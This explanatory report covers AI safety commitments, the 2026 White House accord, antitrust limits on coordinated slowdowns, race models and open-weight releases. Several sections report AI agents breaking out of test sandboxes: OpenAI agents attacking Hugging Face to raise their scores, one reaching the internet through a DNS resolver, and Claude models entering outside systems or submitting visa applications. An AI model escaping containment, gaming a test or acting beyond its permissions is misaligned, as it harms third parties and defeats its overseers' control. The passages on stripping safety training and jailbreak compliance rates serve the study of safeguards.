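The Frontier AI Safety Commitments went further than the promises of 2023. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and China's Z.ai. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set the level at which the company considered risks intolerable and explain how it would keep them below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release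 a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, so at least eight of the 20 signatories did neither that year. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

The frameworks were often vague. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Few companies gave a number for how much risk they would accept or named a capability at which they would stop development. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so companies could have made much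 of the needed improvement by adopting one another's practices. The study assessed only the written frameworks, so it does not show what companies did in practice.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its first safety report on the model until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise it had made in Seoul to be open about testing. Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments. The promise set no deadline for such reports and appointed nobody to judge compliance, so nobody could settle the dispute.

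### Commitments by Chinese companies

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body with close ties to the Chinese government, organised the commitments. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test models for serious risks, protect their data and computers, and be open about what their models can do.

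These promises are similar to those American companies made in 2023 and 2024, though more general than the Seoul commitment to stop at a stated level of risk. Outside researchers have studied the Chinese companies' compliance much less than the American companies'. The two groups also have no shared way to check each other's compliance, so a developer in one country has little reason to rely on promises made in the other.

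### The White House accord of 2026

President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI.

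The accord came after several AI models had broken out of their tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. The signatories agreed that companies training and releasing frontier models should have four layers of protection:

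1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes any problems
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who also checks the controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

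The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that the measures might one day become law. All of them except xAI had already promised external testing in 2023. The greater change is that an outsider should now examine each company's controls as well as its models, and report to directors who don't manage the company.

Zuckerberg was the pledge's main author. According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), he began thinking about the idea at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he sent a draft to other executives before their lunch with Trump and that Huang helped to win support. Six companies were therefore able to agree on a text in about a week, as Olson's argument would suggest, but the text contained no penalties or dates.

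Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The terms make it difficult for companies to police each other, because auditors report to each company's own board and rivals don't see the results. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) points out that companies also appear free to choose their evaluators and keep the findings private.

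The signatories also did not define an independent auditor. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells such assessments and so would gain from stricter rules. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its controls, then agrees to examine only some of them and issues a favourable report. That could satisfy the accord as written, and two companies could both comply even if their audits differed greatly in quality.

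### What the signatories have done since

Trump created a task force to deal with AI companies, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to finish its work, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. Its first action came after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, as Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

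On 3 December the task force met the six companies, which accepted the accord's first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
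| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to have independent board members review its compliance |

None of these deadlines had arrived by early December 2026, so nobody could yet judge whether the companies had complied. The deadlines improve on the original text because anyone will be able to ask a company in January whether it has an auditor and who it is. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also only "aim" to hold the board meetings, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The standards due in January are internal, so the six companies may set them at different levels.

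### Which developers the accord covers

The six signatories account for 48 of the 90 credits (53 per cent) in Stanford HAI's chart of notable models for 2025. Other measures produce different results, as does a comparison with the first 16 companies to sign in Seoul.

| Measure | Accord of 2026 (6 companies) | Seoul, original signatories (16 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Notable-model credits, 2025 | 48 of 90 | at least 49 of 90 |
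| Models on Epoch's 10^25 FLOP list | 24 of 33 | 29 of 33 |
| Developers within a month of the best model, September 2026 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Developers within half a year | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Developers within a year | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

An agreement's coverage of the frontier depends much more on which companies sign than on how many do. Ten more companies added little coverage because most of them were far from the frontier, and only Z.ai was within a year of the lead.

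Five developers within a year of the lead did not sign the accord: Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Thinking Machines. All five have released models with open weights, which an attacker can run without any monitoring by the developer if the signatories' models are too well guarded. Moonshot and Alibaba were also within half a year of the lead, close enough to take customers from an American company that delayed a release.

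The four Chinese developers may not have had a chance to sign. Trump described AI that day as a contest with China with no second place, and said of cooperation, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." Rugaber and colleagues report that the US and Chinese governments had agreed a week earlier to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, but the agreement doesn't commit any company to safety controls.

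Microsoft and Amazon could have signed, since Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. Both build their own models and sell other developers' models through their clouds, and both had signed the 2023 and 2024 commitments. Microsoft was also building a group to work on superintelligence, partly with researchers from Ai2. It could become a frontier developer outside an agreement that its main rivals have signed.

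### What competition law allows

Companies that make agreements with their rivals also have to consider antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from cooperating at their customers' expense. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of their benefits, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Customers who win a case can collect three times their losses.

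Two old antitrust cases show why good intentions are a weak defence. In the 1950s American carmakers agreed to develop pollution controls together. The government sued them in 1969, alleging that they had used the agreement to delay the equipment, and the carmakers settled by promising to stop. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that companies cannot defend themselves by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

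The risk to AI companies depends on what they agree to do:

| Kind of cooperation | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning one another about attacks and software flaws | Low | It needn't affect prices or products, and US agencies said in 2014 that they saw little problem with sharing such warnings |
| Joint safety research | Low | Courts weigh its benefits, and a 1984 law limits damages if the companies notify the government |
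| Common safety tests | Usually low | The risk rises if the tests shut out smaller rivals |
| Asking the government together for regulation | Low | The law protects petitions to government |
| Exchanging release dates or plans for unreleased models | High | Rivals could use them to avoid competing |
| Agreeing to delay models or limit training | Highest | It restricts what customers can buy |

The accord belongs mostly in the upper half of this table, because it doesn't limit speed. If the signatories used their regular meetings to agree on release dates, Trump's signature would probably not protect them from antitrust law. The Supreme Court decided in 1940 that encouragement from officials doesn't excuse a price-fixing agreement unless Congress has authorised it.

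In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Dario Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026), the alleged harm fell on paying subscribers.

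The consumers who are suing will have to show that the companies agreed with one another. Several companies can legally slow down at the same time if each does so because it is worried about its own models. But the suit gives executives a reason to say less in public about slowing down, even though public statements are one of the few ways distrustful rivals can reassure each other.

### Proposed exemptions

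AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning that leading companies would use the exemption to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that deals with the accord's signatories, so an exemption looks unlikely while he holds both posts.

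There is some reason to suspect self-interest when AI companies ask for an exemption that would let them agree to slow down. A leading company loses little from a general slowdown if its rivals must stop at the same time, and it keeps its lead for longer. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks until the government takes charge. But companies could also have an honest reason to want the exemption, since in some models racing ends in catastrophe. The terms of the exemption would matter more than the companies' motives, because one that covered only a pause of fixed length, after a failed safety test and with a government official present, would be much harder to misuse than a general right to agree on speed.

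Lawyers disagree about whether companies need an exemption from antitrust law. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because existing legal routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. For example, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, but this takes time and the answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked contributors to its symposium *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether the law should treat an agreed slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Existing law probably suffices for warnings and research, but few company lawyers would approve an agreed slowdown among the leading companies without a promise from Congress.

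Companies could also pause without negotiating a slowdown directly. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant research and notifies the others, who pause similar work. They all resume once they have adequate precautions.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of coordinated pausing. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another to pause, hire the same auditor and promise it that they will pause if any model fails, or pause because the law requires it. A shared auditor would also solve part of Olson's monitoring problem, since it would see every developer's models. But a court could still treat parallel promises to one auditor as an agreement among rivals, so only a legal requirement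 clearly removes the antitrust risk. The signatories of the 2026 accord each hire their own auditor, so no single auditor sees all their models.

### When a pact can enforce itself

If neither courts nor governments will enforce an agreement, it lasts only while every party prefers keeping it to breaking it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) works out when two rivals in a technology race could keep such an agreement. The preliminary paper is about states, and its main example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear power.

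In the model, one side starts some number of discoveries ahead. In each period, either side can pay for research, which may produce a discovery or cause an accident that harms both. Each advance at the frontier has a small chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then receives a benefit in every later period, and the other side suffers a loss.

Under the pact, the trailing side stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the other side one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. The leader is certain to win, the other side gets useful technology without paying for research, and there are fewer accidents. If either side cheats, both return to racing permanently.

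Stafford and Trager give an example in which a side that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period, and each advance has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough. The pact works only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. The odds in an open race help to explain why:

| Gap at the start | Trailing side's chance of winning a race | Who would break the pact |
|---|---|---|
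| 1 discovery | about 35% | The trailing side |
| 2 discoveries | about 24% | Neither |
| 3 discoveries | about 17% | The leader |

The model's rules determine each side's chance of winning. A side trailing by one has too good a chance to give up, while a side leading by three is too secure in its lead to keep giving its discoveries away.

This result holds only if everyday uses of AI are valuable enough for the trailing side to keep researching however far behind it is, and if the stakes of the final breakthrough are high. If everyday AI is worth less, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, because the trailing side gives up or the leader still wants to prevent the trailing side's accidents. If everyday AI is worth too much, no gap prevents one. Higher stakes can make a pact easier, because the leader has more to lose if the other side catches up.

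Simple payments would work less well than sharing technology. After one large payment, the trailing side could keep the money and go on racing. With regular payments, the leader would stop paying as soon as it was far enough ahead. Sharing technology keeps the trailing side close enough to restart the race, so the leader has a reason to go on sharing. Stafford and Trager find that technology-sharing pacts can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

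Judging by the model, a pact between Anthropic and OpenAI would be difficult. They were within a month of each other in September 2026, so whichever was behind would have too good a chance of winning to agree. Chinese developers have trailed by seven months on average, which might be a more suitable gap for a pact, but nobody knows how many of the model's discoveries a seven-month lead represents. A third developer that stayed out of a pact could also keep the race going. Between two American companies, a deal in which one stops its research in return for the other's technology would be the sort of agreement that the Sherman Act forbids.

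### A workable core or a club

Supporters of small agreements expect them to grow, as the Seoul commitments did when four more companies joined after the summit. Six companies can agree on auditors and tests, show that these work, and then invite others or ask Congress to make them compulsory. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord "a start", though Amodei wants far more restraint. The six include the two leading developers, and their customers may come to expect audits from other companies too.

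Critics think the signatories are writing rules to suit themselves. The signatories can afford auditors more easily than start-ups can, and Desai warns that an expensive process would exclude smaller firms. If Congress turned the accord into law as it stands, the largest companies would have written their own regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. Developers that have not signed the accord remain free to release whatever they like.

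The importance of companies outside a safety agreement depends on what its members promise. Two companies can usefully warn each other about attacks even if nobody else joins. An audit makes a company's own models safer whether or not its rivals have one, and takes little time. But in a slowdown, members lose customers, and perhaps the lead, to companies that haven't signed with each month of delay. With Moonshot and Alibaba within half a year of the best model, six American companies could not slow down by much more than that without losing their lead.

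In 1994, the economist Scott Barrett found a similar pattern in environmental treaties. In his model, the treaties that countries will keep without outside enforcement either have few members or achieve little more than the countries would have achieved anyway. AI companies have so far signed modest agreements, which a small group can keep. A serious slowdown would need the participation of almost every developer near the frontier, including the Chinese ones, and an exemption from American antitrust law.

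## When one organisation acts alone

The six companies that signed the White House accord did not promise to slow down. A developer that wants to be more careful than its rivals can act without their agreement, but it bears the whole burden and the others may not follow. A developer can also publish a model without the others' agreement, and if it has misjudged the danger, they can't take the model back. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone for a few weeks, while other developers went on publishing models for anyone to download.

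### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer's precautions against a model's dangerous abilities protect the public less if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have therefore made some of the promises in their safety frameworks depend on what other developers do. The table compares the terms of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (revised April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025 version).

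| Developer | If | Then the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has a highly capable model and no competitor will soon have one | Delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic | All competitors with such models can make that argument about their own | Matches their precautions, and delays until it can |
| Anthropic | One competitor has a better precaution that is no harder to copy | Makes a significant effort to match it, but doesn't necessarily delay |
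| OpenAI | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own requirements |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | May not adopt its own |

OpenAI starts with strict requirements and may relax them if a rival is careless. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. The clause allowing this still drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay unless its rivals are careful or far behind.

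The number of rivals affects both companies' promises. Suppose each rival has an 80 per cent chance of being careful, independently of the others. With one rival, Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors applies 80 per cent of the time. With five, the chance that all are careful falls to 0.8⁵ ≈ 33 per cent. That leaves a 67 per cent chance that at least one is careless, which could be enough for OpenAI to relax its requirements.

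Anthropic's commitment to delay when it leads would not have applied in September 2026 even if its best model had been capable enough, because OpenAI was only about three weeks behind. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which of its conditions holds.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, with stricter protection at each higher level. If protection fell behind, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and release. From October 2024, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, but pausing remained the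 default until Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. More powerful models had arrived by the time laboratory trials finished. This left Anthropic with a weak case for persuading other companies or governments to act, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

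The protections required at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report by the think tank RAND, which rated security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

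The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of these goals in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system that looks for ways around its biological weapons safeguards.

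Anthropic also promised a report every three to six months on how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report if its case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important details from the public version.

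In April, Anthropic (2026) added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The company has kept revising the policy, and the latest version it lists is 3.4, from July (Anthropic, 2026).

### The dispute over the change

One of Anthropic's board members defended the new policy as more flexible than tying the company "to the mast", according to Semafor. An executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some of them now consider all AI companies' safety commitments worthless and question why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't keep one.

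The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised a public statement on 18 November 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision as well. By 24 November they counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably did not all want Anthropic to restore its old promise.

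The defenders are right that a promise a company would abandon in a crisis gives the public false confidence. But their argument's weakness is that every developer can use it. If each believes it is more careful than whoever would replace it, none of them stops. Anthropic's case holds only if it really is more careful than its closest rivals, and if staying at the front does more to improve their behaviour than to hurry them. The old promise might have tested this, but Anthropic withdrew it before having to choose between pausing and keeping up.

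### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's researchers took about a week to notice. They had monitoring software that could have detected the agents' intentions, but they did not use it on this test because they had underestimated the system, as Yang Chen reported in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*.

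OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in late July and announced this on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

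The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for the newest models OpenAI meant to release. Liu Xiaojie (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that some of this work had resumed by 18 August, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also moved resources towards safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

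Some observers suspected that the pause was a publicity stunt or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders could not rule out either, because OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. But the pause came when the company was under commercial pressure. Liu reports that its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and that some shareholders wanted it to catch up.

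The second pause followed another escape on 20 September. An agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that turns website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI kept ChatGPT running but stopped training and testing its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tried to break the new controls, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

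This time OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person saw it three minutes later (Beijing Business Today, 2026, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*). OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and resumed other work on 1 October. Three weeks later it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

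### Did rivals slow down?

No rival is known to have slowed down because OpenAI did. Google kept releasing models throughout the autumn. Anthropic paused non-essential training and moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work, according to Beijing Business Today, but it did so after its own models had escaped from tests.

The two pauses, about 25 days in total, set OpenAI back only slightly. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so 25 days amounts to about one point, which is less than the margin of error on a typical score. By 19 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's best model on that index. However, the largest training run was on hold for longer than the two weeks, and Altman expected the delay to affect later models more than the next one.

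Anthropic then announced a delay of its own on 30 November. It postponed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It is also moving more than 100 further employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Dario Amodei presented the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident.

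In June Anthropic argued against one developer pausing alone, because this would only change who was in the lead. It said a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in different countries to stop together and check on one another, and that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to Quartz (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's view that month was that no single company should decide the pace of AI. By October OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for developers to act collectively and for governments to intervene.

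Anthropic's November delay was small enough to fit its earlier argument. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), but a delay of that length is worth about 1.6 points on Epoch's index. Investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement.

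Amodei also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own. The difference suggests that a company thinks it can wait much less time if its rivals don't wait too.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that one company's example can still change the others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and finds that those companies then become more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one. But a lab gives up much less by publishing a policy than by delaying a model, and in Gan's race model one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a shared limit would.

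### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider situations where several people can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. They all want what is best for the world, but each has to estimate whether the action would do more good than harm. If each acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic person determines whether the action is taken.

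Suppose an action would do 10 units of harm, and five people estimate its value at −24, −15, −9, −4 and +2. Their average is exactly right, but the fifth person goes ahead. If each of n people has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, and their errors are independent, then

P(someone acts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of five people independently has a 5 per cent chance of acting, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 per cent. With twenty people, it rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent, even though nobody has become more careless or less well-meaning.

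Physicists faced this problem in early 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish measurements that could help show whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and Szilard and other physicists in America then stopped withholding their own results. Two days after the French group's April paper appeared, two German scientists wrote to their government about nuclear explosives.

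The curse is weaker when people's judgements are correlated. If everyone makes the same judgement in half of all cases and judges independently in the rest, the chance that someone acts falls to about 14 per cent for five people and 35 per cent for twenty. But people who make the same mistakes are worse at correcting one another.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. The simplest remedy is for them to share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. This may not be possible if the information is secret or they are competitors.

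Someone who can't consult the others can still reason about what their inaction means. Suppose a release is equally likely to be good or harmful. Each developer recognises a good release 80 per cent of the time and mistakes a harmful one for good 5 per cent of the time. A developer who judges the release to be good can be 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05) ≈ 94 per cent confident. But if four others have independently considered the same release and decided against it, the probability that it is good becomes

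(0.8 × 0.2⁴) / (0.8 × 0.2⁴ + 0.05 × 0.95⁴) ≈ 3 per cent

The developer's choice makes a difference only if everyone else holds back, so the developer should consider their likely reasons for holding back even before it knows what they have decided.

People can also defer to the group, for instance by acting only if a majority would approve. If five independent judges each wrongly approve a harmful action 5 per cent of the time, a majority approves it in only about 0.1 per cent of cases. But a majority sometimes blocks something good. In the example above, at least one of the five recognises a good release almost every time, while a majority does so only 94 per cent of the time.

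Bostrom and his co-authors considered agents who all want to do good. AI companies also want customers and prestige, which makes them harder to coordinate. If four companies refuse to publish a model, a fifth may find it more profitable to publish. Advice on how to reason won't remove that incentive, but a law or an agreement with penalties might.

### Releasing open weights

A developer that offers a model only through its own computers can change or withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, then reversed it within days. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses this control, because people can keep their copies and pass them on. In February 2023, Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and somebody leaked them to the public within about a week.

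Other people can also remove the developer's safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 by retraining it on examples of harmful requests with compliant answers.

The five developers near the frontier that stayed out of the White House accord release open weights, and so do companies further behind, such as Mistral and Nvidia. Moonshot and DeepSeek usually publish their weights, and in September 2026 their best models were about four to six months behind the best closed model. A leading company that withholds a model with a dangerous ability may therefore delay the ability's spread by only about four to six months, unless the companies behind it also hold back.

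The formula for the curse applies to repeated decisions as well as to many developers. If five developers each decide on four risky releases, there are 20 chances to make a mistake. If each decision has a 5 per cent chance of error and the judgements are independent, the chance of at least one harmful release is again 64 per cent.

An organisation that withholds a model may not stop others from releasing a copy, and it may be wrong about the danger. OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. That August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy, which had taken about $50,000 worth of computing power to make. OpenAI released the original in November and reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

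### The case for openness

The curse is a problem only if a release does more harm than good. If a release would be valuable but most developers are too cautious or too protective of their profits to make it, it helps to have many who can act alone. If five developers each have a 20 per cent chance of publishing a useful model, the chance that at least one does so is 67 per cent.

Open weights let outsiders examine a model's internal workings and repeat one another's experiments without the developer's permission. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines and keep its patients' records private. Open models also make customers less dependent on a few companies. When OpenAI cut off access from China in July 2024, Chinese businesses that had built products on its models had to switch. They could have kept using an open model they had already downloaded.

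Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics of open models should measure how much risk these models add to what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. They found that most studies of misuse had not done this. That July the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead.

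That conclusion was reasonable for 2024 models but is weaker for models that can find serious flaws in widely used software. A developer could keep most of the benefits of openness by first offering access to a model on its own computers, then publishing the weights only after some months of use had revealed no serious danger. It would lose some customers by waiting, and a less patient rival could publish first.

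### How DeepSeek's R1 changed other developers' plans

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, with open weights on 20 January 2025. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek charged less than 4 per cent of OpenAI's price for o1. A week later DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day because investors thought developers might need fewer chips.

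Altman welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, its first reasoning model available to non-paying users. It had already planned to release the model around then, so R1 probably influenced the terms more than the date. The same day Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. In August it published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Baidu, whose chief executive had long argued for closed models, announced in February that it would open its next model.

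The largest companies did not cut their spending in response to R1's low price. Google said in early February that it would invest about $75 billion that year, far more than in 2024. Amodei argued that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the usual fall in prices, and that the United States should tighten its controls on chip exports to keep its lead. One company's release had led its rivals to move faster and be more open, and had strengthened the case for restricting China's access to chips.

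Other developers could also change R1 itself. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Retraining can weaken a model's safeguards just as easily, and R1's were already poor. That September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a newer version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. DeepSeek could improve later models, but it could not repair or withdraw the copies of R1 that people had already downloaded.

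## Laws for a changing number of developers

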